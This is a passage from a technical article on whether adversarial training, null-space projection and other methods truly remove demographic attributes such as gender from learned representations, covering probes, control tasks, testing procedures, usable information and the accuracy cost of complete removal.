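Removal methods that depend on a probe can delete the wrong direction from the representation. Null-space projection, for example, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. For the four applicants, the first step would delete the sum of the two numbers and leave their difference, which is 4 for the unqualified man, −4 for the qualified woman and 0 for the other two. Anyone could still identify the gender of two applicants, and the employer could no longer tell the qualified man from the unqualified woman.

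Kumar and colleagues saw similar damage in practice. They started with classifiers that did not use the attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. On the tweet data that Elazar and Goldberg used, repeated projection reduced task accuracy below 60% whenever the attribute and task label were correlated. They also prove, for linear classifiers on a fixed encoder, that mixing some of the attribute into the representation can improve the task margin without changing the adversary's accuracy. The proofs assume simplified representations like the one above, but the experiments used RoBERTa, a full language model.

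### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from its vectors. Then they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict those labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

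A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed accuracy on parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

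The equivalent for demographic data is to give each person a random label. If the same people appear in the training and test data, a probe can identify them by their writing and output the label it learned for them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this type of control on a model's chain of reasoning, giving all internal states at a given position the same random label.

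Low selectivity is not a reason to dismiss a leak. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A buyer of the vectors can also use the most flexible probe available. Memorized labels don't help a probe classify people who were not in its training data, so a flexible probe's success on a test of only such people is real evidence of a leak.

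Another control tests whether training created the pattern by comparing the encoder with a copy whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did better than guessing on every layer, but on none was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes trained on 100 randomly initialized copies. A pattern that training did not create can still be harmful, because a random encoder can preserve enough of the original words to reveal a person's gender.

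### A testing procedure

An employer testing the screening encoder should first split the data into training, development and test sets by person rather than by application. Random splitting can make results too high or too low. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe scored 24% when near-identical examples with opposite labels fell on both sides of the split, and 56% when they stayed together. Such faults are common even in standard benchmarks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 time-series benchmark datasets and found 41 whose test sets were not independent of their training sets.

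Within each group, the employer should balance gender against the task label, and ideally against occupation and anything else likely to correlate with gender. It should then train linear probes and neural networks of several sizes, choose among them on the development group, and score the chosen ones once on the test group. Using only linear probes can make removal look more successful than it is. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), gradient reversal reduced gender leakage from voice recordings especially for linear probes.

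The employer can check the whole procedure by shuffling the gender labels among people, keeping each person's applications together, and retraining the probes from scratch. If k of B shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 99 shuffled runs scores as well as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. If the shuffled runs average well above 50%, information has probably passed between the training and test data.

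A test for a real leak needs to retrain the probe. In simulations in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a test that resampled the items but kept the same probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a shuffling test that retrained it. Barrett and colleagues also tested their probes on tweets with shuffled labels, where the probes scored between 49.5% and 50.3%. They took this as evidence that the probes were not too flexible. But they used these tweets only for testing, and any probe trained on real labels, however flexible it is, will be right about half the time when the test labels are random.

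The result should come with an interval that reflects the number of people. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resampled whole questions rather than single answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. The employer can likewise resample applicants, using the same resamples for each encoder in a comparison. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, also recommends reporting results for each person or centre where those units matter, which would show whether a few people account for the leak. The interval describes only one trained probe, so the employer should also repeat the training from several random starting points.

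Finally, the employer should collect applications from another source, such as a different industry or country, and test the old probe on them without retraining it. It should also train a new probe on their vectors and a classifier on their text.

| Old probe | New probe | Classifier on the text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | The leak extends to the new source |
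| At chance | Above chance | Above chance | The new vectors leak gender through a different pattern |
| At chance | At chance | Above chance | The text reveals gender, but these probes cannot recover it from the vectors |
| At chance | At chance | At chance | The new data cannot test the encoder |

Barrett and colleagues' transfer scores fill in only the first column. Where they are at chance, any of the last three rows could apply.

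## Why does gradient-reversal training leave information behind?

Elazar and Goldberg's fresh probe outperformed the adversary despite being no larger, so the leak probably comes from the training method. Training tunes the encoder against one particular adversary, which keeps changing, and rewards the encoder as much for misleading that adversary as for removing the attribute.

### One step of training

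Adding the adversary's goal to the encoder's gives the full objective:

min (encoder, task classifier) max (adversary) [ task loss − λ × adversary loss ]

The adversary increases this expression by reducing its own loss. Han and colleagues write the objective in this form and solve it with a gradient reversal layer placed between the encoder and the adversary.

On the forward pass, the encoder turns an application into a vector, and the task classifier and the adversary both receive that vector unchanged. On the backward pass, the training procedure computes the gradient of the adversary's loss, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect that loss, and moves the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers it. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder's weights move in the direction that raises the adversary's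 loss. The encoder also receives the task classifier's gradient, without reversal.

Suppose an encoder has a single weight, w, and its input x is one clue, equal to 1 for women and −1 for men. The encoder outputs z = wx. The adversary also has one weight, a, and estimates the probability that the applicant is a woman as 1/(1 + e^(−az)). Ignoring the task, suppose w, a and λ all equal 1. For a woman, z is 1, the adversary's estimate is 73%, and the gradient of its loss is −0.27 with respect to both weights. With a step size of 0.1, the adversary's weight rises to 1.027. Ordinary training would also raise the encoder's weight to 1.027, but the reversal lowers it to 0.973. By symmetry, the updates are the same for men.

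The adversary's new estimate depends on the product of the two weights, which is 0.999, so the estimate is still 73%. The adversary is now better at extracting information from the old vectors, but the encoder produces slightly less revealing ones, so the two changes almost cancel out.

### The adversary's loss sets a floor, not a ceiling

The mutual information, I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s|z), depends on the true probability of each gender given each vector, p(s|z), which nobody knows. The adversary supplies an estimate of that probability, r(s|z). Its average loss, measured in bits, splits into two parts:

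adversary loss = H(s|z) + D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's estimates. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the estimates are exactly right. Substituting for H(s|z) gives

I(z;s) = H(s) − adversary loss + D ≥ H(s) − adversary loss

The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the leak. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) derives the adversarial objective this way and points out that it provides no upper bound. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) calls this a fundamental problem, because a method meant to minimize the leak should minimize an upper bound on it.

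In the same equation, H(s) is fixed by the data, so raising the adversary's loss lowers I(z;s) − D. Training can get the same increase in loss by reducing I(z;s), which removes information about gender, or by increasing D by the same amount, which makes the adversary's estimates worse but leaves the information in place.

With equal numbers of men and women, H(s) is 1 bit. An adversary that answers 50% for everyone has a loss of 1 bit, which shows only that the leak is at least 0 bits, as it is for every representation. The real leak may be as large as 1 bit, the maximum. Suppose z is two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, that always match for men and always differ for women. Neither number alone helps predict gender. A linear adversary can do no better than answer 50% for everyone, with a loss of 1 bit, but a network with one hidden layer can check whether the numbers match and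 identify everyone's gender correctly.

In practice, D has two sources. The best adversary of a given architecture may still be wrong, as in this example, and training may not find the best one. Gupta and colleagues note that most methods update the adversary only once or a few times before changing the encoder again. Moyer and colleagues suggest training the adversary for longer, which should reduce D. This brings the lower bound on the leak closer to its true value but still gives no upper bound, and both groups minimized an upper bound instead.

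### The encoder and adversary can chase each other

The one-weight encoder also shows why more training may not help. At each step, the adversary's weight a changes in proportion to the encoder's weight w, and w changes in proportion to −a. If the steps are very small, a² + w² stays constant, so the two weights travel around a circle.

| Encoder weight, w | Adversary weight, a | Adversary's answers | Fresh probe's accuracy |
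|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Right for everyone | 100% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 50% for everyone | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | Wrong for everyone | 100% |
| −1.41 | 0 | 50% for everyone | 100% |

The encoder hides gender only when w is 0. Training carries w past 0 because the adversary's weight is still 1.41 at that point, so the reversed gradient keeps pushing w in the same direction. The vector then reveals gender again, with the sign flipped. As the adversary adjusts, its own weight passes through zero, and it again outputs 50% for everyone even though the vector identifies gender perfectly. A developer watching only the adversary could not tell this point from the one where gender was hidden. With larger steps, the weights spiral outwards instead of following a circle.

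In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) simulated a linear encoder, task predictor and adversary. With the predictor's weight held at zero, the encoder's and adversary's weights rotated around the equilibrium instead of converging to it. The weights did converge when the adversary was based on the square of the encoder's output. Real networks have many more weights and a task to learn, so their weights need not rotate in this way.

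Training can also stall. Suppose the adversary has two layers with one weight each, a and b, so that its score is abz. If both weights are zero, it predicts 50% for everyone, and changing only one of them makes no difference, so the gradient for each is zero. The encoder's gradient from the adversary passes through the same weights, so it is zero too. The adversary then doesn't improve, and the encoder isn't pushed to remove gender, even though z may reveal gender perfectly and raising a and b together would expose it. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a better solution exists. Training that starts from random weights is unlikely to land exactly on such a point, but it can slow down near one.

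Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev tested adversarial training on a problem with a known perfect solution. They generated points in four clusters on a plane, one in each quadrant. The upper two clusters belonged to one group and the lower two to the other, and the task label recorded whether a point's two coordinates had the same sign. An encoder can solve this by flipping the signs of both coordinates for the lower group. The two groups then coincide, and the sign of the first coordinate gives the task label. Across 100 random seeds, adversarial training was unstable and rarely produced a representation that hid the group. Hiding the group would not have reduced accuracy on this problem, so a conflict between predicting the label and hiding the group cannot explain the failures.

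Adversarial removal is hard to optimize even when the encoder, predictor and adversary are all linear. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) proves that the problem is non-convex in this case. A limit on leakage excludes a cone of directions around the one that best reveals the attribute. Two permitted directions can lie on opposite sides of the cone, with their average inside it, so a gradient method moving between two acceptable solutions may pass through ones that leak too much. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), describes adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", with poor settings causing it to diverge quickly.

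One way to keep the adversary from lagging behind the encoder is to compute the best adversary from a formula. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, replaced the adversary with kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear method whose best fit can be computed exactly. For each batch, they computed that fit and then adjusted the encoder, taking into account how the fit would change in response. The encoder was therefore always trained against the best adversary of this type for the current batch, rather than one fitted to earlier vectors.

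One experiment compared training with an exact adversary to ordinary adversarial training, using German credit records to hide age while predicting creditworthiness. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 81% of the time, and a classifier using the original records was right 87.0% of the time. After ordinary training, a newly trained probe scored 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points over five runs. After training with the exact adversary, it scored 80.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

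The new method was clearly steadier, but this test of what it removed was weak. The fresh probe was only a logistic regression, and when groups are unequal in size, it can do no better than a constant guess even if a little information remains. The method also compressed each record to a single number of fixed length, which left little room for anything except the task label. On photographs of celebrities, Sadeghi and colleagues found the largest advantage when the task and the attribute were correlated. Gender and smiling are almost independent in that dataset, and every method they tested, including ordinary adversarial training, succeeded in hiding gender while predicting whether a person was smiling.

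### Confident wrong answers are informative

In the third row of the cycle, the adversary is wrong about everyone, so reversing its answers would identify everyone correctly. The reversal objective still rewards the encoder heavily, because the reward grows with the adversary's loss. If the adversary assigns 50% probability to an applicant's true gender, its loss is 1 bit. If it assigns 1%, its loss is 6.6 bits, and the encoder's reward is more than six times as large, even though the vector reveals as much as it would if the adversary had assigned 99%.

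The gradient of the loss with respect to the adversary's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the adversary gives to the true gender. This gradient scales the encoder's update, so the update is small when the adversary is confidently right. The update is still not zero at 50%, where the encoder should stop, and it grows as the adversary becomes confidently wrong.

A fully trained adversary would not stay consistently wrong, because it could lower its loss by reversing its predictions. But the adversary usually lags behind the encoder during training, so it can keep making these errors.

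With more than two categories, an adversary's answer can reveal information that its loss does not measure. Roy and Boddeti give an example with three categories, in which the first is correct. One adversary assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, and another assigns 0.33 to each. Both give the correct category the same probability, so their losses are equal and training does not favor either answer. But only the first answer shows that the vector still contains information about the categories, because it gives the second and third different probabilities.

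Roy and Boddeti's fix, MaxEnt-ARL (maximum entropy adversarial representation learning), changes only the encoder's objective. The adversary is still trained to predict the attribute, but the encoder is now trained to maximize the entropy, or uncertainty, of the adversary's prediction instead of the adversary's error. With two categories, entropy is highest when the prediction is 50% for everyone. At that point the push on the encoder is zero, and on either side it points back towards 50%. In the one-weight example, w now shrinks steadily towards zero instead of passing through it. Roy and Boddeti's simulated weights, which had rotated under the old objective, converged under the new one. The new encoder objective also doesn't use the attribute labels, so the encoder can learn from records that have only the task label.

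The 50% target suits groups of equal size. If two thirds of applicants are men, an adversary with no information about an applicant's gender should put the probability that the applicant is a man at 67%. Pushing that probability to 50% is therefore not the same as removing information about gender.

Roy and Boddeti trained new classifiers on the finished representations. On artificial data with four clusters, where the attribute was a point's colour, the classifier's accuracy was 63% with the new objective and 70% with the old one. On the face photographs that Xie and colleagues had used, accuracy at identifying the lighting fell from 57% to 40%, which is still twice the level of guessing. The strongest result was on the Adult dataset of American census records, where the task is to predict income and the attribute is gender. The classifier identified gender 65.5% of the time, slightly less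 often than the roughly 67% achieved by always answering "man", so by this test the encoder had removed gender completely.

### Other classifiers found what the adversary missed

Balunović and colleagues attacked representations of the Adult data from three adversarial methods: MaxEnt-ARL, LAFTR (Madras and colleagues), and Adversarial Forgetting, which learns a mask that suppresses parts of the vector. For each method, they measured how accurately a classifier from the same family as the training adversary could predict gender, then tried an attack from outside that family.

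| Method | Attack from the training family | Attack from outside | Change in the outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00% | 85.18% | Vectors rescaled first |
| LAFTR | 72.05% | 84.58% | Larger network |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.68% | 74.50% | Vectors rescaled first |

Balunović and colleagues do not state whether these are raw or balanced accuracies. The 50.00% for MaxEnt-ARL suggests balanced accuracy, because a constant answer on this dataset would have a raw accuracy of about 67% or 33%, and they report balanced accuracy elsewhere in the paper. The uncertainty matters most for Adversarial Forgetting, where the 66.68% from the training-family classifier would be a substantial leak if balanced but no better than a constant answer if raw. All three outside attacks did better than chance by either measure.

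For LAFTR, the scripts that Balunović and colleagues released use an outside network with three hidden layers of 200 units. The other two attacks follow an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, in which a classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict gender from the MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting vectors. They then applied standard scaling, a routine step that subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the same kind of classifier could predict gender easily.

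The one-weight example suggests how this could happen. Under the maximum-entropy objective, w shrinks towards zero, but any nonzero value still separates men from women perfectly. Suppose w has fallen to 0.001, so that men have the value −0.001 and women 0.001, and two thirds of the people are men. The adversary can lower its loss by adding a constant that favours men. Its weight would have to reach about 700 to outweigh that constant, so it labels everyone a man. Standard scaling turns the two values into −0.71 and 1.41, and an ordinary weight is then enough to tell the groups apart.

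Scale is probably not the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues repeated the MaxEnt-ARL experiment with batch normalization in the adversary, which rescales its inputs during training, and the results hardly changed. They also updated Adversarial Forgetting's adversary ten times for each update of the other networks, as its inventors advised, but the attribute still leaked. They conclude that these methods may only hide the attribute from the adversary.

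The two rescaling attacks stay within the family of classifiers used in training. A network's first layer can already multiply each number by any factor and add any constant, so rescaling the vectors doesn't let the network compute anything new. The adversary's architecture could have predicted gender, but training did not produce the weights to do it. The same failure can affect a fresh probe, since Gupta and colleagues' probe had detected nothing in the unscaled vectors. A developer who follows Elazar and Goldberg's advice should therefore rescale the vectors before training the probe.

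The results for LAFTR are better evidence that the choice of classifier family matters, because some of its representations looked fair only when simple classifiers used them. Gupta and colleagues scored representations from 0 to 1 on how well classifiers could predict income from them at various demographic parity gaps, where higher is better. On the Adult data, LAFTR scored 0.264 with a support vector machine as the income classifier, 0.155 with a one-layer network, 0.105 with a two-layer network and 0.089 with a random forest. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which has no adversary, scored 0.327 with the support vector machine and 0.303 with the random forest, and never scored below 0.246.

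One obvious fix is to use more varied adversaries. Han and colleagues' diverse ensemble, which penalizes adversaries for learning similar internal representations, made the task classifier's errors more equal. On balanced test tweets, the gap between the two dialect groups in the share of happy tweets correctly identified was 31.8 points without an adversary, 12.0 with an ordinary ensemble and 8.4 with the diverse one. Accuracy at predicting race from the task classifier's output fell from 70.1% without an adversary to 61.1% with the diverse ensemble.

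A linear probe could still recover race from the vector feeding that classifier almost as well as it could without an adversary. Each adversary in the ensemble had three layers, so it could represent the simpler linear rule that the probe found. Making the adversaries more varied had not led training to find that rule and remove the information it used.

A method can appear to remove demographic information under one test and fail under another. Xie and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression and found almost no leak. Moyer and colleagues trained encoders with the same method on the Adult data and tested them with their own classifier, which identified gender correctly 88.8% of the time. Always guessing the larger group would be correct 67.5% of the time.

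## Is an attribute removed if only some observers fail to find it?

Researchers judge removal by two standards. The strict standard requires the mutual information I(z;s) between the representation z and gender s to be zero, so that no observer can learn anything about gender from z, however much computing power they have. The weaker standard requires only that a specified family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, be unable to recover gender from z. An encoder that meets only the weaker standard has suppressed gender but not removed it, because a classifier outside the family may still recover it.

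Meeting the strict standard ensures that every later decision based on z alone satisfies demographic parity. Processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality), so if z contains no information about gender, neither does an employer's decision computed from z. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves this guarantee for any classifier. Experiments with probes, however, can test only the weaker standard. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, write that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute is gone or "merely harder to recover".

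### Why a one-to-one encoder removes nothing

Suppose an encoder always gives the same application the same vector, and never gives two different applications the same vector. An observer with unlimited computing power could run every possible application through the encoder and find the one that produces a given vector. The vector therefore reveals exactly as much about gender as the application did:

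I(z;s) = I(x;s)

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) prove this in *10 Years of Fair Representations* for networks whose activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, never maps two different numbers to the same number. The proof also requires weights that give different inputs different outputs. A layer whose weights are all zero, for example, gives every application the same vector. But because there are only finitely many texts of a given length, almost any choice of weights gives each one a different output, even if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

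In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a GPT-style model that starts from random weights and goes through ordinary training will, with probability 1, never give two different prompts the same vector at the last position. They also tested about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from a model's internal vectors. Their algorithm tries possible tokens (words or word fragments) one position at a time until the resulting vector matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it fully recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm needs the vectors from every position. The last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient way to invert it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from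 Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute. By the strict standard, the last vector contains everything in the prompt, even if little of it can be extracted.

An encoder can remove gender in the strict sense only by adding noise or by merging different applications into the same vector. Merging works only if it combines men's and women's applications in the right proportions. With equal numbers of men and women overall, a vector shared by 30 men and 30 women reveals nothing about gender. If 30 men and 10 women share it, an observer who guesses "man" is right 75% of the time. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that shuffling the two groups' vectors is not enough, because someone may be able to reverse the shuffle.

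An encoder that receives the applicant's gender as an input can map a man's application and a woman's application to the same vector without merging any two applications from the same group. Balunović and colleagues do this with two one-to-one encoders, one for each group. An observer who doesn't know which encoder produced the shared vector can't tell which of the two applications it came from.

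Noise can remove gender without merging groups of applications. If an encoder outputs one binary digit for gender but flips it at random half the time, an observer learns nothing from the digit.

The theorem also doesn't always apply to real networks, because the common ReLU activation turns every negative number into zero and computers round numbers, both of which can merge different inputs. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, using software that automatically searched for the best classifier of the protected attribute. For four deterministic methods, including adversarial training, the classifier performed well above chance at many or all settings. For the other four, which added noise or limited the numbers in the vector to a few values, it approached chance when the penalty on leakage was strong. One of these four used no noise, so coarse rounding can be enough.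 An adversarially trained network with ReLU activations still leaked the attribute, which suggests that a network that can merge inputs won't necessarily merge the ones needed to hide it. The methods also differ in their training objectives, so noise and rounding may not explain the whole difference.

### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the weaker standard a measure. They start with a family V of predictors, each of which takes a representation and assigns a probability to each gender. A predictor's log-loss for one applicant is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true gender. H_V(s|z) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach, and H_V(s) is the lowest that one can reach without looking at z. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

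I_V(z→s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s|z)

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information I_V(z→s) equals the mutual information. For the usual families of classifiers, it can only be equal or smaller. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines gender as guarded with respect to V if I_V(z→s) is below a small threshold, ε. Even a perfectly trained adversary measures only the information that its own architecture can use.

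Processing data can increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. An observer with unlimited computing power gains nothing new because it could have done the processing itself, but a limited observer may not have been able to.

Encryption is the clearest example, and Xu and colleagues use it. With a public-key system such as RSA, an encrypted message and the public key together determine the original message, so someone with unlimited computation could recover it. The encrypted text therefore has as much mutual information with the message's topic as the original text has. But a text classifier applied to the encrypted message learns almost nothing about the topic. Decryption adds no mutual information, yet it raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the classifier can learn from plain text. Neural networks are useful for a similar reason. They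 turn pixels into features that contain no new information about what is in the image but make it easier to predict.

An encoder could hide gender from some observers but not others by encrypting each applicant's gender with a randomized cipher and adding the result to the vector. Realistic probes would fail to recover it, but anyone with the key could read it. Giving the probes more computing power would not necessarily help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to every observer who lacks the secret seed and has a realistic limit on computation.

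### The exclusive-or example

A much simpler pattern can also hide gender from a whole family of classifiers, as in the earlier example of two numbers that match for men and differ for women. If the numbers are random bits z1 and z2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, then gender s is their exclusive or, with 0 for men and 1 for women. The table compares a linear threshold with a neural network that has two hidden units.

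| z1 | z2 | s | Linear threshold: 1 if z1 + z2 > 0.5 | Network: max(0, z1 + z2) − 2 × max(0, z1 + z2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The two bits determine gender, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The network can use all of it, but logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, can use none. A linear score is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, so a group's average score depends only on the average of each bit. Both bits average 0.5 for men and for women, so the two groups have the same average score. Log-loss is convex, so spreading scores out around their average cannot lower the average loss. Giving everyone the same score would therefore do at least as well, and the best such score gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 1 bit. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph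 and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that if every group has the same average vector, no linear predictor can beat a constant one on any convex loss.

The linear threshold is still right for three of the four points, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more. For any linear score, the score at (1, 1) is the sum of the scores at (0, 1) and (1, 0), minus the score at (0, 0). If the two women's points score 1 and the man's point at (0, 0) scores −1, the other man's point must score 3. Logistic regression then gives the correct gender a probability of 73% at three points but only 5% at the fourth. The average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than answering 50% for everyone.

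A logistic probe can miss a leak that a simple threshold finds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, after linear erasure, a fully fitted logistic probe gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. This result follows from the mathematics and does not test whether other classifiers can recover the attribute.

Limiting a family's weights, for example by penalizing large ones, creates a different problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a predictor that always assigns slightly more than half the probability to the correct answer. If it assigns 51%, it identifies everyone's gender correctly, but its loss is 0.97 bits, so it seems to recover only 0.03 bits of information. A claim that an attribute is guarded should therefore specify both the score and the family of predictors.

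Processing can also expose the hidden gender. If a buyer adds the product z1 × z2 to the vector as a third number, then z1 + z2 − 2 × z1 × z2 equals s at all four points. Logistic regression can now predict gender with a loss that approaches zero as its weights grow, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information remains 1 bit. Multiplying pairs of features before fitting a linear model is routine, so a buyer could expose gender unintentionally.

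### What a linear guarantee covers

Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a linear classifier's output can reveal an attribute that linear classifiers cannot predict from the representation. They proved that yes-or-no decisions cannot reveal it to a restricted family of predictors, which check which side of a linear threshold the vector falls on and then report one of two fixed probabilities. The employer's decision is itself a linear threshold on z, so whatever a predictor in this family can do with the decision alone, another member can do with z. The decision therefore cannot leak more usable information than z does.

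The restriction matters because the result fails for ordinary logistic regression. In the exclusive-or example, logistic regression cannot use any information about gender. But an employer could use a linear rule to invite everyone with at least one bit equal to 1. This rule invites every woman but only half the men, so anyone who learns whether an applicant was invited gains an average of 0.31 bits of information about gender.

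Measuring accuracy instead of log-loss avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if the groups are of equal size and no linear threshold can beat chance by more than ε, the demographic parity gap of any linear yes-or-no decision is at most 2ε. In the exclusive-or example, the best threshold beats chance by 0.25, so the limit is 0.50, which is the gap the employer's rule produces. Belrose and colleagues also show that equal group averages give every linear classifier statistical parity, but only in its average scores. Decisions that compare a score with a threshold can still violate parity, as the employer's rule does.

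Classifiers with more than two possible answers can reveal still more. Suppose the employer uses the same two bits to assign applicants to four departments. The model computes a linear score for each department and picks the highest. Subtracting 0.5 from each bit turns the four points into the corners of a square centred on zero, and each department's weights can then point towards a different corner. Two departments receive only women and two receive only men, so the assignment reveals everyone's gender. This is possible because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

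Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They applied a linear erasure method to BERT's vectors for the biographies, after which linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the larger group. They then trained classifiers to sort the biographies into categories chosen to reveal gender. Four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These categories were not professions, so the experiment shows what a hostile user could do, not what a typical job classifier would reveal. Classifiers trained to distinguish between pairs of real professions leaked much less than two-category classifiers trained to reveal gender.

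Some researchers now report several kinds of leakage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a nonlinear probe and a separate linear probe for each value of the task label. The separate probes would expose the exclusive-or pattern if z1 were the task label, because gender depends only on z2 among applicants with the same z1. The paper presents its main results as better task performance at the same level of linear leakage, not as complete removal.

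Nonlinear families have the same limitation, as the larger network's attack on LAFTR showed. Xu and colleagues trained representations to minimize the information usable by one of three families, then attacked each representation with all three. One family predicted the attribute by a weighted vote of the training examples, and the others were networks with two and three layers. The hidden attributes were gender in census records, age in credit records, and combinations of age and gender in health records. Each family usually extracted the least from representations trained against it. In one case, training against the weighted vote mixed the groups more evenly, but a two-layer network still recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857.

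### Choosing a standard

The weaker standard suits an organization that knows which model will use the representation. If an employer keeps the vectors in-house and feeds them to one linear classifier, it needs protection only against what that classifier can compute. Belrose and colleagues note that for a more complex model, the family of models guarded against must be expressive enough to match it. The employer also has to consider how many different answers the model can give and whether anyone will add products of existing features, or other new features, before the vectors reach the model. If it replaces the model, it has to check the guarantee again.

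The weaker standard is also easier to test. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of numbers, but Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating V-information from a sample if the family is not too complex and its losses are bounded. For typical families, the limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires about four times as many applicants.

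The strict standard suits a job board that sells vectors to unknown buyers, because the board cannot predict which classifiers they will use. Balunović and colleagues argue for guarantees that hold against any adversary, partly because regulators were drafting rules that would hold organizations accountable if they could not guarantee non-discrimination.

Even the strict standard assumes that the buyer has no other relevant data. In the exclusive-or example, a job board could publish only z1, which is independent of gender. But a buyer who gets z2 elsewhere could combine the two to identify everyone's gender. To protect against such buyers, z must be independent of gender even for someone who already has the other data.

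Strict removal may also conflict with keeping useful information. Simai and colleagues train an encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the original vector from z and the protected attribute. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, then z keeps all the other information. Their training method does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the other information is independent of the attribute, an assumption they call idealized. It is often false for job applications. If the women in the data have less experience on average, for example, an encoder cannot preserve every applicant's exact experience and also make z independent of gender.

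## How much usefulness must be given up to remove an attribute completely?

If a protected attribute is correlated with the task label, an encoder that removes the attribute completely must also lose some information about the label. The loss depends on the share of each group that has the positive label (the group's base rate). Zhao and Gordon proved a minimum loss of accuracy that applies to every encoder, however it is trained.

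### The cost in accuracy

Suppose 60% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a job are qualified. If the encoder has removed gender completely, an employer who relies only on its vectors will invite the same share of each group.

Within a group, the share of wrong decisions is at least the difference between the share invited and the share qualified. If the employer invites 45% of the men when 60% are qualified, for example, it must reject at least 15% of the men wrongly. Adding the two groups' errors gives

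men's error + women's error ≥ |0.60 − q| + |q − 0.30| ≥ 0.30

The second step uses the triangle inequality. The distance from 0.60 to q plus the distance from q to 0.30 is at least 0.30. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points, the difference in base rates. Their average is at least 15%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

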